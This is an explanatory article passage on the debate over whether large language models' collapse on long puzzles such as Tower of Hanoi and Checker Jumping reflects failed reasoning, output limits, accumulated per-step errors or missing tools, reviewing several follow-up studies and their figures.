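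Later models may also use thinking tokens differently. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro used steadily more tokens on Blocks World as the plans became more complex, without the fall seen in 2025. But Gemini performed well on these tasks, so the study may not have included problems large enough for token use to start falling.

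## Does a failed move list show a failure of reasoning?

An illegal move ends an attempt at a puzzle, but it doesn't show why the model made it. The model may not have known how to solve the puzzle, or it may have known the method but run out of space or made a slip while carrying it out. Critics of "The Illusion of Thinking" have proposed several explanations in which the model knew the method, and Shojaee and colleagues answered some of them in the November version.

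### Output limits

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens in one response. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves and fits at about 41,000 tokens, while a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 and doesn't. But the models collapsed at around eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,600 tokens.

An earlier version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the collapse much better because it assumed that a model rewrote the complete list after every move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit.

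Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated 8 tokens per move and called failure inevitable at about 13 disks. They wrote that this matches the reported results, but the models failed with four or five fewer disks. They also pointed out that thinking uses up to 20,000 tokens of the token budget on moderately hard puzzles. A 12-disk solution would still fit in the remaining tokens.

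Lawsen's revised argument is that models choose to stop early, perhaps because they misjudge how much space they have. He cites an answer posted on Twitter in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". A later experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues supports this, since most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came from giving up.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the answers went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, they report that the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that had stopped early would have left a short list of legal moves. But these figures don't completely rule out abbreviation. A model might write the opening moves, replace the middle with a comment and finish with the last few moves. The researchers' program removes comments, so the simulator could then report an illegal move at the gap.

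Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had just reached. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

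Output length can't explain Gemini's failures in this experiment. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues blame the structural complexity of the larger puzzles, but their results don't establish that, because splitting the task across prompts doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right. A model that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong will still solve an eight-disk puzzle only 8 per cent of the time.

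### Accumulated slips

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. Its success rate on N disks, S(N), is then p to the power 2^N − 1. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so:

S(N + 1) = p × S(N)²

Since p is close to 1, adding a disk roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 per cent of the time, which implies an error on about one move in 150. The same error rate gives these predictions for other sizes:

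| Disks | Moves | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (observed) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 3 per cent averages less than one success in 25 attempts. With nine disks, such a model would fail all 25 about 43 per cent of the time, even though it was no worse at any single move. Khan and colleagues criticise the original paper for omitting this kind of baseline. They calculate that a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per move would solve the 13-disk puzzle only 44 per cent of the time.

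But independent slips don't explain all the results. The leading reasoning models solved more than half of the puzzles that took around 100 moves. If those puzzles had seven disks, the models' error rate was at most about 0.55 per cent per move, and their failed eight-disk answers should have gone wrong around move 100 on average. The reported errors came around move 50. This comparison is rough, because the figures may come from different models, but it suggests that errors became more frequent on the larger puzzle.

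Shojaee and colleagues also point to collapses on much shorter puzzles. If a model made errors at the same rate per move as DeepSeek-R1 did on the Tower of Hanoi, it would solve 24-move Checker Jumping 85 per cent of the time and 11-move River Crossing 93 per cent of the time. The 2025 models mostly failed both. Errors must have been far more common on those puzzles, so the individual moves were probably harder to get right.

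Another experiment tested whether randomness in the output caused the collapse. A language model scores every possible next token and normally picks among them partly at random. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the token with the highest score. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and at four blocks instead of 30 on Blocks World.

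Setting the temperature to zero removes errors caused by unlucky sampling, but not errors in the model's computation. If the model gives an illegal move the highest score, it will choose that move every time. The test also can't measure a success rate well, because the model should give nearly the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. It can easily score zero on a puzzle that it solves 18 or 44 per cent of the time with sampling.

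Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied computational errors on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a model couldn't copy a memorised list, and supplied a rule that determines every move. To find the disk for move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always goes round the towers in the same direction. The models didn't have to search or plan, but their accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

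Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors fit their data poorly. They suggest that the errors come from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Giving a little weight to irrelevant tokens does no harm in a short text, but these small errors add up as the text grows, and eventually the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy, a, has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of plausible wrong alternatives. When q is 2, the formula reduces to:

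a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

Accuracy is 98 per cent at half the length 1/√r, 63 per cent at that length and 22 per cent at twice that length. Small errors can therefore produce a long run of near-perfect scores followed by a steep fall.

Raju and Netrapalli take the formula's good fit as evidence that reasoning didn't fail. The supplied rule is better evidence of this, since a formula with two adjustable numbers could also fit a collapse with another cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked when the prompt forced the model to use one method, so they suspect that Gemini had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. That would resemble the inconsistency across puzzle sizes that Shojaee and colleagues reported.

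Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated execution from planning with an even simpler task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step. But without thinking, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its runs after 15 steps.

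The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and the model then made more mistakes. This also happened with larger models. It didn't happen with Qwen3 reasoning models, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so this effect doesn't directly explain the collapse of reasoning models on the puzzles. However, the experiment removed their earlier thinking traces between steps, so it didn't test whether a mistake within a long trace leads to more mistakes later in that trace.

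Thinking also let models execute far more steps in one response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without thinking, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Unaided execution was therefore improving quickly in 2025, at least on sums.

### Errors at particular steps

Pushkin and Abbé, of the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, found that errors were rare on every step of the Tower of Hanoi but clustered on a few steps of Checker Jumping. This difference determines whether it helps to ask a model for the same step repeatedly and choose the answer by vote. Suppose a program keeps asking until one answer leads by three votes. If the model is wrong 8 per cent of the time, a wrong answer wins at most about once in 1,500 steps. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the right answer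 wins only 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a bigger lead makes it win even less often.

Pushkin and Abbé compared this kind of voting with LEAD, their method of looking several moves ahead. These are GPT-5.2's success rates on Checker Jumping:

| Checkers of each colour | Voting on single steps | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% |
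| 17 | 0% | 80% |

Voting worked with 14 and 16 checkers but failed with 13, 15 and 17. The content of particular boards is a better explanation than solution length, which can't account for this pattern. On its hardest steps with 13 checkers, GPT-5.2 usually added an extra blue checker to a long row of blue ones, while o4-mini tended to leave out a red one. Most of o4-mini's errors came from writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they didn't test this.

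These copying errors don't seem to show a failure to understand the puzzle. But they appeared with a dozen or more checkers of each colour, in a test that required the full board after every move. They don't explain why the 2025 models failed with four checkers, when there were no long rows to copy and the prompt asked only for moves.

Models do much better on the Tower of Hanoi when the task is split into single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports a 20-disk solution, just over a million moves long, that was produced by using separate model calls for each move, voting on the answers and discarding suspicious-looking responses. The result shows that a model can choose each move correctly when it sees only the current position. The surrounding program keeps the record and counts the votes, though, so the result doesn't show that a model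 can produce the whole list by itself.

### Code and tools

Instead of a full list of moves, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. However, he ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely, and the models may have remembered the code, since solutions to this puzzle are common online.

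Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer attribute the collapse to an "agentic gap", meaning that models can work out what to do but have no means of doing it. Without tools, o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable cases impossible. When it could run Python, it solved that case and another with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first strategy for 20 pairs was wrong, but it found the mistake by running a simulation and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, a standard model, also had Python but submitted an invalid answer.

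The five-pair result is the better evidence, because it compares the same puzzle with and without tools. The 20-pair case is much easier than its size suggests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with the same boat and no code. This was also a case study, so it gives little idea of how often tools help.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools raise scores without improving reasoning. They compare the puzzles to a maths exam in which students integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the students understand the method. They also ask how a model that can't follow a sequence of steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools.

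Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, provide evidence on that last question. They generated random logical circuits, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. Each circuit adds up many small terms and outputs whether the total is odd or even. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 examples of the circuit's output, and has to find the next term. To do this, it must first work out how the known terms affect each example, which takes more computation as the circuit gets deeper. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

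They tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with and without the ability to run code:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 without code | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 without code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused four of Sol's six failures with code at the greatest depth. Models that almost always failed to execute the computation themselves could therefore write programs that did it, which Shojaee and colleagues had doubted.

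Koplow and colleagues also tested whether models could work through a program they had written without running it. They let two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models solve a step with code, then kept the successful program in view for the next step but didn't let the models run it. Both fell to roughly the level of guessing, even with three chances to revise their answers.

### Is execution part of reasoning?

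Shojaee and colleagues agree with many of their critics that models have trouble executing long procedures, but the two sides disagree about whether executing them reliably without help is part of reasoning.

There is a good case that a failed move list does show a failure of reasoning. A conclusion depends on every step that leads to it, and a model that recites the rules of River Crossing and then breaks them hasn't applied them. Writing code can't always make up for unreliable execution. Sinha and colleagues argue that failures of execution aren't failures of reasoning, but they acknowledge that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program and that calling the right tools also requires reliable execution.

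One argument against treating a failed move list as a failure of reasoning is that someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably still make a mistake while dictating 1,023 moves. Nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason, and it would be sensible for them to write a program instead. A test that forbids programs and gives zero for a single mistake measures reliability as well as understanding.

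This second argument is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where models have learned the method and each move needs little thought, than for River Crossing with three pairs or Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour. The 2025 models failed the last two puzzles within 24 moves, and nobody has shown that they had a correct plan.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and they kept that sentence in the November version of their paper. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, a manuscript on a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Koplow and colleagues list it among reported solutions to open problems, and they take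 these solutions as a sign that reasoning models can to some extent go beyond their training data.

AI systems newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 have produced proofs that nobody had found before. They couldn't have copied these proofs, and every step of a proof has to hold. The proofs are strong evidence against a general barrier to reasoning about new problems, but they don't settle whether the two earlier models faced one.

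The proofs are also a poor test of unaided execution. A proof only has to succeed once, and researchers or models can discard failed attempts and repair promising ones. The puzzle experiments scored each answer as written and didn't allow code. On Koplow and colleagues' deepest circuits, leading models still scored close to zero under similar conditions in 2026, the same year OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes manuscript.
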